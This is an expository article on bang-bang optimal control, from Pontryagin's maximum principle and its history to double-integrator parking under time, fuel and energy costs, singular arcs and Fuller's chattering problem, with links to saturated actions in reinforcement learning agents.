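# Bang-bang optimal control and saturated actions in reinforcement learning agents

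## Background: why an optimal action can be forced to its limit

Bang-bang control uses only the extreme values of an adjustable quantity and switches abruptly between them. For example, a household heater on a thermostat is either fully on or fully off, and the thermostat switches it when the room gets too cold or too warm. Similarly, a driver who has to cover an empty stretch of road and stop at the far end as soon as possible uses full throttle and then full braking.

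The heater switches between extremes because its hardware has no half-power setting. The car's pedals have a continuous range, but the driver uses almost none of it. Using only the extremes makes the heater less comfortable, because the temperature rises and falls around its setting. The driver loses nothing, since any gentler use of the pedals means arriving later. In the 1950s and 1960s, control theorists worked out when the extremes are optimal even if intermediate values are available. The answer depends less on whether the goal is to save time than on how the adjustable quantity enters the equations. The subject has since come up again in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act by trial and error. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) observe in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* that these agents often choose actions at the boundaries of the allowed range.

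### State, action, objective

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines its future. For a car on a straight road, position and velocity are enough. The *action*, which control theorists call the *control*, is the quantity the controller chooses at each moment, such as a thrust or a torque. *Action limits* bound it above and below, and a change of units turns them into −1 and +1. The *objective* is the quantity the controller tries to maximize, here the total over time of a reward r(s) that depends on the state s. The textbook by Liberzon (2011) minimizes a cost instead, which is the same problem with the sign flipped. Reaching a target in the least time is also a problem of this kind, with a reward of −1 per second until the system arrives.

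A system is *control-affine* if its rate of change is a part that ignores the action plus a part proportional to the action:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

Here f(s) is the drift, or how the state changes when the action is zero, and g(s) gives the direction and strength of the effect of one unit of action. Both can be highly nonlinear functions of the state, but in a control-affine system the action must enter linearly.

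Machines that push on things mostly meet this condition because of Newton's second law. If a is the engine's force on a mass m, then m dv/dt = (other forces) + a, and dividing by m shows that a enters the acceleration only through the term a/m. A robot arm's joint accelerations are likewise linear in its motor torques, with a matrix of inertias in place of m. Whether a machine meets the condition also depends on what one counts as the action. A propeller's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a drone is control-affine in thrust but not in rotor speed. If the rotor spins only one way, though, the least and greatest thrusts still occur at the least and greatest speeds.

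### The maximum principle

Choosing the best action is hard because every action changes all the states that follow, so the controller seems to need the whole future at once. Pontryagin's maximum principle, which a group of Soviet mathematicians around Lev Pontryagin published in 1956, replaces that problem with a choice at each moment. It introduces a second vector p(t), the *costate*, with one component for each component of the state, and a function called the *Hamiltonian*:

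H(s, a, p) = r(s) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

The dot means: multiply matching components and add them up. If an action plan is optimal, then some costate exists that obeys dp/dt = −∂H/∂s along the way, and at every moment the optimal action gives H its largest value over all allowed actions, with s and p held fixed. When the end time is fixed, the end state is free and no reward attaches to it, p finishes at zero. (In certain degenerate problems the reward drops out of H, and Liberzon carries an extra multiplier to cover them.)

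Liberzon uses dynamic programming, a related theory, to show that the gradient of the best achievable remaining cost, with its sign reversed, acts as the costate. In terms of reward, each component of p is the extra future reward per unit increase in that component of the state, wherever the gradient exists. For example, if the velocity component of p is 0.4, a small increase in velocity now adds future reward at a rate of 0.4 points for each metre per second. The Hamiltonian adds the reward coming in now to the future reward gained from the change in the state, which is found by multiplying each state component's rate of change by its costate and summing. In the free-end problem, p ends at zero because no time remains in which a change in the state could affect the reward.

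Now collect the terms that contain the action:

H = [r(s) + p·f(s)] + φa, where φ = p·g(s)

The bracket is the same whatever the action, so only φa matters. Control theorists call φ the *switching function*. Take a cart of mass 2 kg whose velocity has the price 0.4, so that φ is 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 for each newton of force. Going from 5 newtons to 6 raises H by 0.2. Going from 6 to 7 raises it by 0.2 again, and so does every further newton, so there is no reason to stop before the motor does. A sloping straight line over an interval is highest at one end. With limits of −1 and +1 this gives the sign rule:

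- a = +1 if φ > 0
- a = −1 if φ < 0
- a undetermined if φ = 0

Only the sign of φ determines which limit the optimal action takes. A value of φ that barely favors applying force calls for exactly as much force as a value a thousand times larger in magnitude. The optimal action therefore jumps from one limit to the other as φ passes through zero, even though the choice of action hardly matters at that point. To a first approximation, a controller that switches slightly early or late loses very little, because φ is small near the switch.

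The usual calculus method of setting the derivative to zero fails here. The derivative of H with respect to a is φ, which is generally not zero at the optimum because the maximum is at the edge of the range. Liberzon lists this among the reasons the older calculus of variations could not simply be extended to problems with bounded actions.

The same reasoning applies when the reward includes a term proportional to the action. If each unit of a reduces the reward by k, the switching function becomes p·g(s) − k and the sign rule still applies. *Singular Solutions in Problems of Optimal Control* states more generally that the optimum is "formally" bang-bang when the control appears linearly in both the dynamics and the objective. A penalty on the square or absolute size of the action breaks this linearity and changes the optimum. With several actions, each has its own switching function and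 sign rule. The allowed combinations form a hypercube, and the sign rules select one of its corners, of which there are 4 for two motors and 64 for six.

The maximum principle gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for optimality, so a plan can satisfy them and still be terrible. Let ds/dt = a, start at s = 0, and let the reward be s², which grows as s moves away from zero in either direction. Sitting still satisfies the conditions because s, p and φ all stay at zero, which makes H the same for every action. Its total reward is zero, the lowest possible, while moving at full speed in one direction for a time T gives a total reward of T³/3.

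The test may also be applied to a problem that has no optimum. Liberzon illustrates this with Perron's paradox, which assumes that a largest whole number N exists and concludes that N is 1, because otherwise N² would be larger. Similarly, a vehicle that can travel at any speed below 1 can cover one unit of distance in any time longer than 1, so no trip is the fastest. Including the limits in the allowed range removes this problem. Liberzon proves that for a linear system with such limits, a fastest control exists whenever some control reaches the target.

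The sitting-still plan also shows the other gap, which is that the sign rule doesn't determine the action when φ is zero. This is harmless at isolated instants, since those are just the switches, but if φ stays at zero for a stretch of time (a *singular arc*), something else has to determine the action.

### From relays to a theorem

Engineers used bang-bang controllers before anyone had proved the theorem. Hemesath (1964), in *On the Determination of Time Optimal Controls for Linear Stationary Systems*, describes the typical device, a relay that applies full voltage to a positioning motor in a direction set by the sign of the error. The device was simple and cheap, but it overshot and reversed repeatedly, and without damping it would never settle. Reversing the relay slightly before the error reached zero shortened the oscillation, which raised the question of exactly when to reverse. In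 1950 Hopkin defined the best performance as a return to rest with zero error in the shortest time. Hopkin and McDonald each argued heuristically that, for simple second-order systems, full force with a well-timed reversal achieves this. Donald Bushaw's 1952 Princeton thesis treated second-order systems that oscillate when left alone as a problem in pure mathematics.

Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1956) then gave a general proof in *On the "bang-bang" control problem*. In an earlier RAND report, from March 1955, they remarked that people had so far assumed the bang-bang answer "on an intuitive basis", although Bushaw, LaSalle and Rose had proved it in various cases. For linear systems that settle to rest on their own, Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross proved that there is a fastest control to rest that keeps every component at full strength throughout. If the system also has real, distinct and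 negative characteristic roots, so that it settles without oscillating, each component of the control changes sign at most n − 1 times, where n is the number of state components. Hemesath calls this the first rigorous proof for a fairly general class of systems.

Pesch and Plail (2012), in *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control*, trace the maximum principle to an air combat problem that occupied both sides in the Cold War: how to steer a fighter in the least time into a good position against an attacker. By 1950, Magnus Hestenes at RAND had written down an early form of the principle, with the pilot's angles chosen to maximize a Hamiltonian. But Hestenes worked in the tradition of the calculus of variations and assumed that the controls varied continuously inside an *open* set, which excludes the boundary values that bang-bang controls take.

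Pontryagin, a topologist who had turned to applied mathematics around 1952, met members of the Soviet air force in 1955 and took the first important step toward the maximum principle "during three sleepless nights". The 1956 announcement, with Vladimir Boltyanskii and Revaz Gamkrelidze, allowed closed sets of controls but wrongly presented the condition as sufficient for a locally optimal control. Gamkrelidze proved the principle necessary and sufficient for linear problems, and in 1958 Boltyanskii showed that in general it is only necessary. Pesch and Plail suggest that the Moscow group benefited from knowing little of the older theory. This is plausible because the older theory assumed open sets of controls, but it is hard to test.

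### The bang-bang principle for linear systems

Joseph LaSalle, in the United States, extended the theory to linear systems whose coefficients change over time, and textbooks often name the general result after him. A linear system with constant coefficients has the form ds/dt = As + Ba, where A and B are constant matrices and each component of a is between −1 and +1. By the *bang-bang principle*, if some allowed control can reach a state in a given time, a bang-bang control can reach it in the same time. Liberzon notes that the principle needs no further assumption about the system.

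The bang-bang principle relies on averaging. Suppose a trolley can move at any speed between −1 and +1 metres per second and has to move 0.3 metres in one second. It can roll steadily at 0.3 metres per second, or go forward at full speed for 0.65 seconds and back at full speed for 0.35. Both methods end in the same place at the same time, but they follow different paths, and the principle guarantees only the endpoint. Restricting the controller to extremes therefore does not worsen the best achievable result when the objective depends only on where and when the trolley arrives. This guarantee no longer holds if the objective also depends on what happens along the way or on control effort.

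In this version, controls that stay below their limits can sometimes be just as fast. Suppose two such trolleys, each with its own motor, start 1 metre and 0.5 metres from their targets, and the task ends when both are on target at the same moment. The far trolley sets the minimum time of one second, and it must run at full speed to achieve it. The near trolley's motor doesn't have to stay at its limit, because it can travel at half speed, or overshoot at full speed and come back, without changing the total time.

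A condition called *normality* rules out such slack. Let b be the column of B that belongs to one action component. The system is normal if, for every such column, the vectors b, Ab, A²b, …, Aⁿ⁻¹b span the whole state space. This means each action component must be able to influence every direction of the state on its own. The two-trolley system is not normal, because each motor can move only its own trolley. In a normal system, every time-optimal control stays at the corners of the action cube, switches finitely many times, and is unique except for its values at the switching instants.

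The proof starts from the costate equation, which for a linear system is dp/dt = −Aᵀp, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. Each switching function φ = p·b is therefore a combination of exponentials, sines and powers of t. If such a function is zero over a whole interval, it and all its derivatives are zero everywhere. Up to sign, the derivatives of φ are p·Ab, p·A²b and so on. If φ and its derivatives are all zero and the vectors b, Ab, A²b and so on span the space, then p must be zero, which the maximum principle rules out in a least-time problem. So φ has only isolated zeros, and the sign rule fixes the action everywhere else.

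The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Time-optimal control problem* states that the maximum principle is also sufficient under this condition when the target is a resting point of the system. It also states that the optimal control switches at most n − 1 times when the eigenvalues of A are real. Systems that oscillate may need more switches, with no fixed limit.

### Policies, returns and two kinds of rough behaviour

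All of this assumes known f and g, which a reinforcement learning agent usually does not have. The agent acts in short time steps. At each step it observes all or part of the state, and its *policy*, usually a neural network, maps the observation to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The environment then changes state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return. Seyde and colleagues connect this to the older theory by treating each step's reward as the continuous reward collected during that step. The maximum principle does not carry over directly to discrete time, but they find the steps in their experiments short enough for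 the continuous theory to be a good approximation.

The standard choice for continuous actions is a *Gaussian policy*. The network outputs a mean and a spread for each action component, and the agent explores by drawing its action from the corresponding normal distribution. A normal distribution is unbounded, so a draw can fall outside a motor's limits and must be brought into range. *Clipping* replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. With limits of ±1, a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, about 32% of actions land exactly on a limit, even though the mean is midway between the limits. *Tanh squashing* passes the draw through a smooth S-shaped function that turns 1 into 0.76 and 3 into 0.995 but never quite reaches 1. A *saturated action* therefore has to mean one at or very near a limit.

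Saturation is different from *jitter*, the rapid back-and-forth change of a policy's actions, and an agent can show either without the other. A drone that holds full thrust through a long climb is saturated but steady. A motor command that flickers between 0.45 and 0.55 at every step jitters without coming near a limit. Seyde and colleagues mention the concern that abrupt switching may make a machine less stable and wear it out faster. That concern is about how often and how far the action changes, which its closeness to a limit does not measure.

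Saturation and jitter also need separate measurements. *Near-boundary occupancy*, the share of executed actions within a stated margin of a limit, measures saturation, and the average change from one action to the next measures jitter. A run that spends 50 steps at +1 and then 50 at −1 has an occupancy of 100%, but its average change is only 0.02 per step because it switches once. The flickering motor has an occupancy of zero and an average change of 0.1. Squaring the changes before averaging reverses the order, giving 0.04 for the bang-bang run and 0.01 for the flickering motor, so which run counts as smoother can depend on the formula.

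## Parking a car in least time, with least fuel and with least energy

A car of unit mass stands on a straight, level, frictionless road, one metre short of a parking spot. It has to stop on the spot. Its position is x, its velocity is v, and the action a is the force from the engine or brakes, which equals the acceleration because the mass is 1. The action must stay between −1 and +1. With the spot at x = 0, the problem is:

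dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, starting from x = −1, v = 0 and ending at x = 0, v = 0

Control theorists call this system the *double integrator*, because integrating the action twice gives the position. It also describes a satellite turning about one axis. Burachik, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) note in *Best Approximation Optimal Control for Infeasible Double Integrator and Douglas–Rachford Algorithm* that people often use it to introduce new ideas in optimal control and to test new numerical methods. It is simple enough to solve by hand under several objectives.

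### Least time

With a reward of −1 per second, the Hamiltonian is

H = −1 + p₁v + p₂a

where p₁ is the price of position and p₂ the price of velocity. The action multiplies only p₂, so p₂ is the switching function. The costate equations are

dp₁/dt = −∂H/∂x = 0
dp₂/dt = −∂H/∂v = −p₁

Therefore p₁ is constant, and p₂ is a straight line in time with slope −p₁, so p₂ crosses zero at most once unless it is zero everywhere. If p₂ were zero everywhere, p₁ would also be zero and H would be −1. This is impossible because the maximum principle also requires H to be zero throughout when the arrival time is free. The fastest control is therefore always at a limit and switches at most once.

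This car has to speed up and then lose all the speed it gained, so it thrusts at +1 and brakes at −1 for equal times. Thrusting for t seconds covers t²/2 metres, and braking covers the same distance, so t² = 1 for a 1-metre trip. The car thrusts for 1 second, passes the halfway point at 1 metre per second, and brakes for 1 second, taking 2 seconds in total. At the start v = 0 and a = 1, so H = 0 requires p₂ = 1. Since p₂ falls to zero at the switch, p₂ = 1 − t and p₁ = 1. This value of p₁ matches the time saved per metre by starting closer. A trip of d metres takes 2√d seconds, so starting one centimetre closer saves about a hundredth of a second, or one second per metre.

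The same reasoning gives a rule for any starting position and velocity. Under constant action +1, the car moves along a parabola x = v²/2 + constant in the plane of position and velocity. Under −1, it moves along x = −v²/2 + constant. Only one parabola of each kind passes through the target, and the halves that lead into it form the *switching curve*:

x = −(1/2)v|v|

To the left of the curve the best action is +1, and to the right it is −1. Once on the curve, the car follows it to the target. Since v²/2 is the stopping distance under full braking, the driver should accelerate until the remaining distance equals the stopping distance and then brake. Liberzon notes that the maximum principle generally gives only a schedule of actions over time, because the optimal action depends on the costate. Here the costate drops out and the rule depends only on the car's position and velocity, so it can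 serve as an exact standard for other controllers, including a learning agent trained on the same car.

The rule also covers starts in which the car is already moving. If the car is one metre short of the spot and rolling away from it at 1 metre per second, a formula in the Technical University of Denmark's *Time Optimal Problems* (2019) gives a least time of 3.45 seconds. The car slows, stops half a metre further back and sets off towards the spot, all under the same action of +1, so its change of direction doesn't involve a switch. A car only 0.25 metres from the spot and approaching at 1 metre per second can't stop in time, because it needs 0.5 metres. It brakes fully, overshoots by 0.25 metres and comes back, which takes 2 seconds in all, the same as the trip from rest one metre away.

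### The price of stopping short of the limit

Suppose the controller may use only a fraction c of the available thrust and braking. Each half of the trip covers ct²/2 metres, so t = 1/√c and the whole trip takes 2/√c seconds. At 90% of full thrust this is 2.11 seconds, about 5% more than the minimum. At 50% it is 2.83 seconds, or 41% more. Near the limit, each percent of thrust given up adds about half a percent to the trip time, so a controller that never reaches its limits can be nearly as fast as the fastest one, which is always at them.

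Engineers often accept this loss because the exact switching rule works badly on a real machine. Noise, delays or errors in the model can put the machine on the wrong side of the curve, and the action then flips back and forth. *Improved Control Design Methods for Proximate Time-Optimal Servomechanisms* (Salton, Chen and Fu, 2012) describes a popular remedy from hard disk drives. The controller accelerates at full strength but plans its braking at only a fraction of the maximum, typically 0.5 to 0.8, and switches to a gentler linear controller near the target. The unused braking is a reserve that prevents overshoot.

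If the car accelerates at full thrust and then brakes at 0.8, it takes 2.12 seconds, 6% more than the minimum. Braking at 0.5 takes 2.45 seconds, 22% more. These figures leave out any time lost in the final linear phase. Salton and colleagues propose two controllers that avoid most of this loss, one by adding damping near the target and the other by replacing the handover with a single continuous rule. In their experiments both practically eliminated the need for a reserve, so how much reserve a practical controller needs depends partly on its design.

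### Least fuel

A rocket's fuel use is roughly proportional to its thrust, so the natural measure of fuel use is the absolute value of the action, added up over the trip. The problem also needs a deadline or a penalty on time, because otherwise a slower trip would always use less fuel and no best control would exist. In this example, the car has exactly 3 seconds.

The Hamiltonian is now H = −|a| + p₁v + p₂a. The costate equations are the same as before, so p₂ is still a straight line. The terms that contain the action are p₂a − |a|, which equals (p₂ − 1)a for positive actions and (p₂ + 1)a for negative ones. These are two straight lines that meet at a = 0, so the maximum is always at −1, 0 or +1:

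- a = +1 if p₂ > 1
- a = 0 if p₂ is between −1 and +1
- a = −1 if p₂ < −1

This is bang-off-bang control. As p₂ falls from above 1 to below −1, the car thrusts, coasts and brakes. The thrust and the braking must last equally long, and if each lasts τ seconds, the coasting speed is τ. The distances covered in the three phases are τ²/2, τ(3 − 2τ) and τ²/2, which add up to τ(3 − τ). Setting this equal to 1 gives τ = (3 − √5)/2 = 0.382. The engine is off from 0.382 to 2.618 seconds, which agrees with the general formula in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Constrained Optimal Control* (2008). The fuel used is 2τ = 0.764. The integral of a² is also 0.764, because |a| is always 0 or 1 and so equals a².

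On a frictionless road, the trip that uses the least fuel still uses full thrust to speed up and slow down. A trip that speeds up once and slows down once uses fuel equal to twice its top speed, so the car should keep its top speed as low as the deadline allows. To do that, it must reach that speed as quickly as possible and hold it for as long as possible, because a gentler start would require a faster cruise.

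*Optimal Control for Linear Systems with L1-norm Cost* (Agrachev and Kazandjian, 2024) proves a version of this for linear systems with several action components, where the overall size of the action is always 0 or 1. Fuel then equals the time the engine is on. The paper treats least-time control as the special case in which the deadline is the shortest possible time and the engine is never off. For the car, the least fuel for a deadline of T seconds is T − √(T² − 4). Extending the deadline by 5%, from 2 seconds to 2.1, therefore reduces the fuel by 27%, from 2 to 1.46.

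Capping the thrust saves much less fuel than coasting does for the same travel time. A car limited to 90% thrust takes 2.11 seconds and uses 1.90 units of fuel, while a car that uses full thrust and coasts can park in the same time with 1.44 units.

MIT OpenCourseWare also replaces the deadline with a weight b on fuel and minimizes time plus b times fuel. Working this out for the car gives an acceleration phase lasting 1/√(1 + 2b) seconds. With b = 1, the trip takes 2.31 seconds and uses 1.15 units of fuel, compared with 2 seconds and 2 units when b = 0. Coasting begins at a new switching curve, and braking still begins at the old one. As b approaches zero, the two curves merge and the coasting disappears.

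*Maximum Hands-Off Control* (Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić, 2014) shows that the least-fuel control also leaves the engine off longest. The action never exceeds 1 in size, so a control's fuel use is at most the time its engine is on. The two are equal for the least-fuel control, which is bang-off-bang. A control that ran the engine for less time would therefore use less fuel than the least-fuel control, which is impossible. The car coasts for about three quarters of its trip, and railways also use coasting to save energy.

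Their proof assumes that the problem is *normal*, which here means that p₂ does not remain exactly at +1 or −1. This assumption can fail for the double integrator. Suppose the car starts 2 metres from the spot, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and has 3 seconds to stop there. It only has to lose its speed, which takes 1 unit of fuel however it brakes. It can coast for 1.5 seconds, brake fully for 1 second and wait for the last half second, or it can coast for 1 second and brake at half strength for 2 seconds. Both trips cover 2 metres and use the same amount of fuel, so an absolute-value cost permits extreme actions here but doesn't require them.

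### Least energy

The third objective is to minimize the integral of a², again with a deadline of 3 seconds. Control theorists loosely call this integral *energy*. In an electric motor, it is closer to the heat lost in the windings, because torque is roughly proportional to current and heat to the square of current.

The Hamiltonian is H = −a² + p₁v + p₂a. As a function of a, it is a parabola instead of a straight line or a curve with a corner. H is greatest where its slope, p₂ − 2a, is zero, so a = p₂/2 provided this is within the action's limits. Since p₂ is a straight line in time, so is the action. The car must end at rest, so the line must cross zero halfway through, which gives a = m(1 − 2t/3). The distance covered is 9m/6, which must equal 1, so m = 2/3. The action falls steadily from 0.667 to −0.667 and never reaches a limit. Its energy is 4/9, or 0.444. The top speed is 0.5 metres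 per second, so the fuel is 1.0.

Here are the results, along with those of a car whose thrust is capped at 4/9, which also takes 3 seconds:

| Plan | Time (s) | Largest action | Fuel | Energy | Share of time at ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least time | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Least fuel | 3 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 25% |
| Least energy | 3 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.444 | 0% |
| Thrust capped at 4/9 | 3 | 0.444 | 1.333 | 0.593 | 0% |

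The least-energy trip uses 31% more fuel than the least-fuel trip, and the least-fuel trip uses 72% more energy than the least-energy trip. The capped trip has the smallest peak possible for a 3-second trip, but it uses more fuel and more energy than the least-energy trip. A "gentle" action can therefore mean one with low fuel use, low energy use or a low peak, and a plan that is gentle in one of these senses may be wasteful in another.

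With an absolute-value penalty on effort, each additional unit of thrust adds as much penalty as the first, so there is still no reason to choose a thrust between zero and the maximum. With a squared penalty, the first small amount of thrust adds almost nothing and each further amount adds more than the last, so the best thrust is usually somewhere in between. Penalizing effort is therefore not enough to remove extreme actions, because the shape of the penalty also matters. Seyde and colleagues use the same three cases (no effort penalty, an absolute-value penalty and a squared penalty) to classify the simulated robot tasks in their experiments.

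Even a squared cost can't keep the action moderate when the deadline is too tight. For trips shorter than √6 ≈ 2.45 seconds, the straight line would start above the limit of 1, so the best action stays at +1 for a while, falls in a straight line to −1, and stays there. At a deadline of 2 seconds, the sloping part vanishes because only the bang-bang control arrives in time.

Tightening the limits has the same effect as shortening the deadline. The least-energy control for the 3-second trip must be clipped once the limits are below 0.667, and the trip becomes impossible below 0.444. For the impossible case, Burachik and colleagues look for the allowed control that is closest, in squared distance, to one that would complete the trip. They prove that this allowed control is bang-bang with at most one switch.

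### How a small quadratic penalty leads back to bang-bang control

Now give the squared cost a weight w. In any control-affine system, the terms of the Hamiltonian that contain the action are φa − wa², where φ is the switching function. The slope φ − 2wa is zero at φ/(2w). If that value is outside the limits, the best allowed action is the nearest limit, because a parabola falls steadily on either side of its top. The general rule is therefore:

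a = φ/(2w), clipped to the range from −1 to +1

Stanford's *Pontryagin's Minimum Principle (PMP); computational methods* (2026) calls this "saturating" control. The action is proportional to φ when φ is between −2w and 2w, and at a limit otherwise. As w shrinks toward zero, the sloping part becomes narrower and steeper, until the action reaches a limit for any fixed nonzero φ, as in bang-bang control, where the sign of φ determines which limit applies.

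The weight w affects the action only if the objective has another term besides energy. In the 3-second problem, energy was the only term, so doubling w would double the costate and leave the action unchanged. If the deadline is dropped and the objective is travel time plus w times the energy, the action does depend on w. When w is at most 1, the car starts at full thrust, so H = 0 gives p₂ = 1 + w at the start. p₂ then falls linearly to −(1 + w) at the end. The action is strictly between its limits only while p₂ is between −2w and 2w, so it is at a limit for a fraction (1 − w)/(1 + w) of the trip.

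| Weight w | Time (s) | Largest action | Share of time at ±1 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 3.000 | 0.667 | 0% | 0.444 |
| 1 | 2.449 | 1 | 0% | 0.816 |
| 0.1 | 2.011 | 1 | 82% | 1.767 |
| 0.01 | 2.000 | 1 | 98% | 1.974 |

With w = 1, the action reaches its limits only at the first and last instants. With w = 0.1, it ramps from one limit to the other in 0.37 seconds, and with w = 0.01 the ramp lasts 0.04 seconds. A quadratic penalty therefore does not guarantee moderate actions, because the optimal control is nearly bang-bang when the penalty's weight is small compared with the rest of the objective.

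At w = 0.1, the ramp adds only 0.6% to the travel time and saves 12% of the energy. It adds so little time because it reduces the action around the switch, where φ is near zero and the action has little effect on travel time. A cap on thrust reduces the action everywhere, including at the start and end, where φ is largest. With 2.11 seconds available, the car capped at 90% uses 1.71 units of energy, while the best clipped-line control uses 1.34.

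People who compute optimal controls numerically use this kind of smoothing on purpose. Many solvers follow gradients to find the unknown initial costate, and an abrupt switch makes those gradients unreliable. One remedy is to add a small energy term to the cost. *A New Smoothing Technique for Bang-Bang Optimal Control Problems* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the cost unchanged and replaces the sign of φ with φ/√(δ + φ²), where δ is a small constant. In a test on a least-time problem for an oscillating mass, starting from 10,000 random guesses, the solver found a solution in 95.6% of runs with this method, 95.9% with an established method that also alters the equations of motion, and 88.2% with a hyperbolic tangent in place of the sign. The new method was also the fastest of the three. The smoothing is there to help the calculation, and the aim is still to get as close as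 possible to the bang-bang solution.

The absolute-value and squared costs can also be combined as k|a| + wa². The action is then zero while φ is between −k and k. Outside that range it grows in proportion to the excess, with slope 1/(2w), until it reaches a limit. Nagahara and colleagues recommend such a mixture for machines that can't change their action abruptly but should still have stretches with the engine off. They prove that the resulting control is continuous in time. It approaches bang-off-bang control as w goes to zero and least-energy control as k goes to zero. They conclude that one can't maximize both smoothness and time off, so the two weights set a compromise.

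### Costs on changing the action

None of these costs penalizes changes in the action. One way to do so is to penalize the *total variation*, the sum of the sizes of all changes during the trip. The least-energy action falls from 0.667 to −0.667, so its total variation is 1.333. *Optimal control of the double integrator with minimum total variation* (2019) shows that the smallest possible value is exactly two thirds of this. The action that achieves it stays at one constant level until the midpoint, then switches to another. For the car, the levels are +0.444 and −0.444, which is the capped trip in the first table.

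So minimizing the total change in the action produces an abrupt jump, just as minimizing fuel produces full thrust. Minimizing the sum of the squared changes favours gradual change instead. If the controller updates its action every hundredth of a second, the single jump of 0.889 adds 0.79 to that sum. The least-energy line changes by a larger total amount, but in about 300 tiny steps whose squares add up to 0.006.

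Minimizing fuel may not limit the number of switches. In *Minimum switching control for systems of coupled double integrators*, Garulli, Giannitrapani and Leomanni consider a spacecraft whose thrusters are either on or off and have to hold it near a set direction against a constant disturbance. Suppose the disturbance is half as strong as the thruster. Any schedule that fires the thruster only against the disturbance and keeps the craft within bounds has the thruster on half the time on average, so all such schedules use the same fuel, but they can differ greatly in how often the thruster fires. If the craft may drift 1 unit either way, one firing every 8 seconds is enough. If it may drift only 0.01 units, the thruster must fire every 0.8 seconds, with ten times as many switches and more wear for the same fuel.

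## Problems where the best control is moderate, or switches without end

In the least-time car parking problem, the switching function is zero only at the moment the control switches. In other control-affine problems, it can stay at zero for the whole trajectory. Its sign then never determines the action, and the best action can lie well inside its limits.

### A best control of zero

Liberzon gives an example with two state components and an action u between −1 and +1:

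dx₁/dt = x₂² − 1, dx₂/dt = u, from (1, 0) to (0, 0) in the least time

Suppose a raft is one unit upstream of a buoy in midstream, and its crew want to reach the buoy in the least time. The distance left is x₁, the sideways distance from midstream is x₂, and the control u is the sideways speed at which the crew row. The raft drifts at speed 1 in midstream, but at only 0.75 half a unit to either side. It starts in midstream and any rowing would take it into slower water, so the fastest plan is not to row at all, which gets it to the buoy in 1 unit of time. The only optimal control is therefore zero throughout, even though the action enters linearly and the objective is time, as in the car problem.

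A crew that always rows at full speed can come close to a trip time of 1. One excursion out and back gives a time of 1.116, and ten smaller ones, alternately left and right, give 1.0008. Adding excursions, which means switching more often, always brings the time closer to 1, so there is no best bang-bang control. The bang-bang principle for linear systems therefore does not carry over to nonlinear ones. The detours lengthen the trip because the raft's speed depends on its path.

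The Hamiltonian is H = −1 + p₁(x₂² − 1) + p₂u, so p₂ is the switching function. Its rate of change is −2p₁x₂, which is zero in midstream. This means p₂ can start at zero and stay there, which makes the whole trip a singular arc.

Because p₂ must stay zero, all its derivatives must be zero too, and this determines the action. Each extra unit of distance adds one unit of time, so p₁ = −1. The first derivative of p₂ is then 2x₂ and the second is 2u, which is zero only if u = 0.

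Extreme actions and singular arcs can occur in the same plan. If the raft starts near the bank and has far enough to go, the crew should row to midstream at full speed and then stop rowing. Liberzon reports that in systems with two state components and analytic f and g (a strong form of smoothness), every least-time path consists of finitely many pieces, each of which either uses an extreme action or is a singular arc.

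### Ruling out singular arcs

A test for singular arcs uses the *Lie bracket* of f and g, which measures how much the order of drifting and pushing matters. Suppose a system follows its drift f for a short time ε, then g for ε, then the reverse of f for ε, then the reverse of g for ε. It ends up displaced from its starting point by about ε² times the Lie bracket, which is zero if the order makes no difference.

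With ε = 0.1, the car ends up 0.01 metres from its starting point, because it gains speed before it drifts back. The raft, starting in midstream, ends up only 0.001 units away. That displacement is of order ε³, so the bracket is zero in midstream.

The derivative of the switching function p·g is the dot product of p and the bracket. On a singular arc the switching function and its derivative are both zero, so the costate p is perpendicular to both g and the bracket. In a plane, if these two vectors point along different lines, only p = 0 is perpendicular to both, and the maximum principle excludes p = 0 in a least-time problem. For the car, g changes the velocity and the bracket changes the position, so singular arcs are impossible. For the raft, they are possible only in midstream. Systems with more state components may need brackets of brackets. In a linear system with one action, the first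 bracket and the repeated brackets are, up to sign, the vectors Ab, A²b and so on from the normality condition.

### Fuller's problem

Now let the car from the parking problem minimize the integral of its squared distance from the spot, instead of its travel time. It must still end at rest on the spot, and the arrival time is free. A. T. Fuller presented this kind of problem at a congress in Moscow in 1960. The Hamiltonian and costate equations are

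H = −x² + p₁v + p₂a, dp₁/dt = 2x, dp₂/dt = −p₁

If p₂ is zero for a stretch of time, p₁ must be zero too, and so must x and v. The only singular arc is therefore the car at rest at the target. Until it arrives, the car is always at full thrust or full braking, as in the least-time problem, but here it switches between them infinitely many times.

The least-time driver brakes when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance, 0.5v². Under Fuller's objective, getting close early lowers the total, and a small overshoot adds little because the distance is squared. The best driver therefore brakes slightly later, at a remaining distance of 0.4446v², and overshoots. The same problem then repeats on a smaller scale. Multiplying times and velocities by λ and distances by λ² leaves the equations of motion unchanged and multiplies every plan's total by λ⁵, so the ranking of plans stays the same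 and the best driver overshoots every time.

Starting from rest 1 metre away, the car makes its first four switches at 1.03, 2.31, 2.62 and 2.69 seconds, and completes infinitely many by 2.72 seconds. It overshoots by 5.9 centimetres, then by 3.4 millimetres in the other direction, then by 0.2 millimetres. The remaining time shrinks by a factor of 4.13 with each switch. *Chattering Phenomenon in Quantum Optimal Control* (Robin, Boscain and colleagues, 2022) compares such *chattering* to a ball that loses speed at each bounce and, in the ideal case, bounces infinitely often before coming to rest.

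They also give a short proof that a certain quantum system must chatter, and the same argument works for the car. Suppose there were a last stretch with constant action a, and let s be the time left until arrival. The distance is then x = as²/2. After arriving, the car can stand on the spot at no cost, which is the singular arc, so p₁ and p₂ are zero at arrival. Working backwards from there gives

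p₂ = −as⁴/12

This has the opposite sign to a, which violates the sign rule. So there can be no last stretch, and the number of switches must be infinite.

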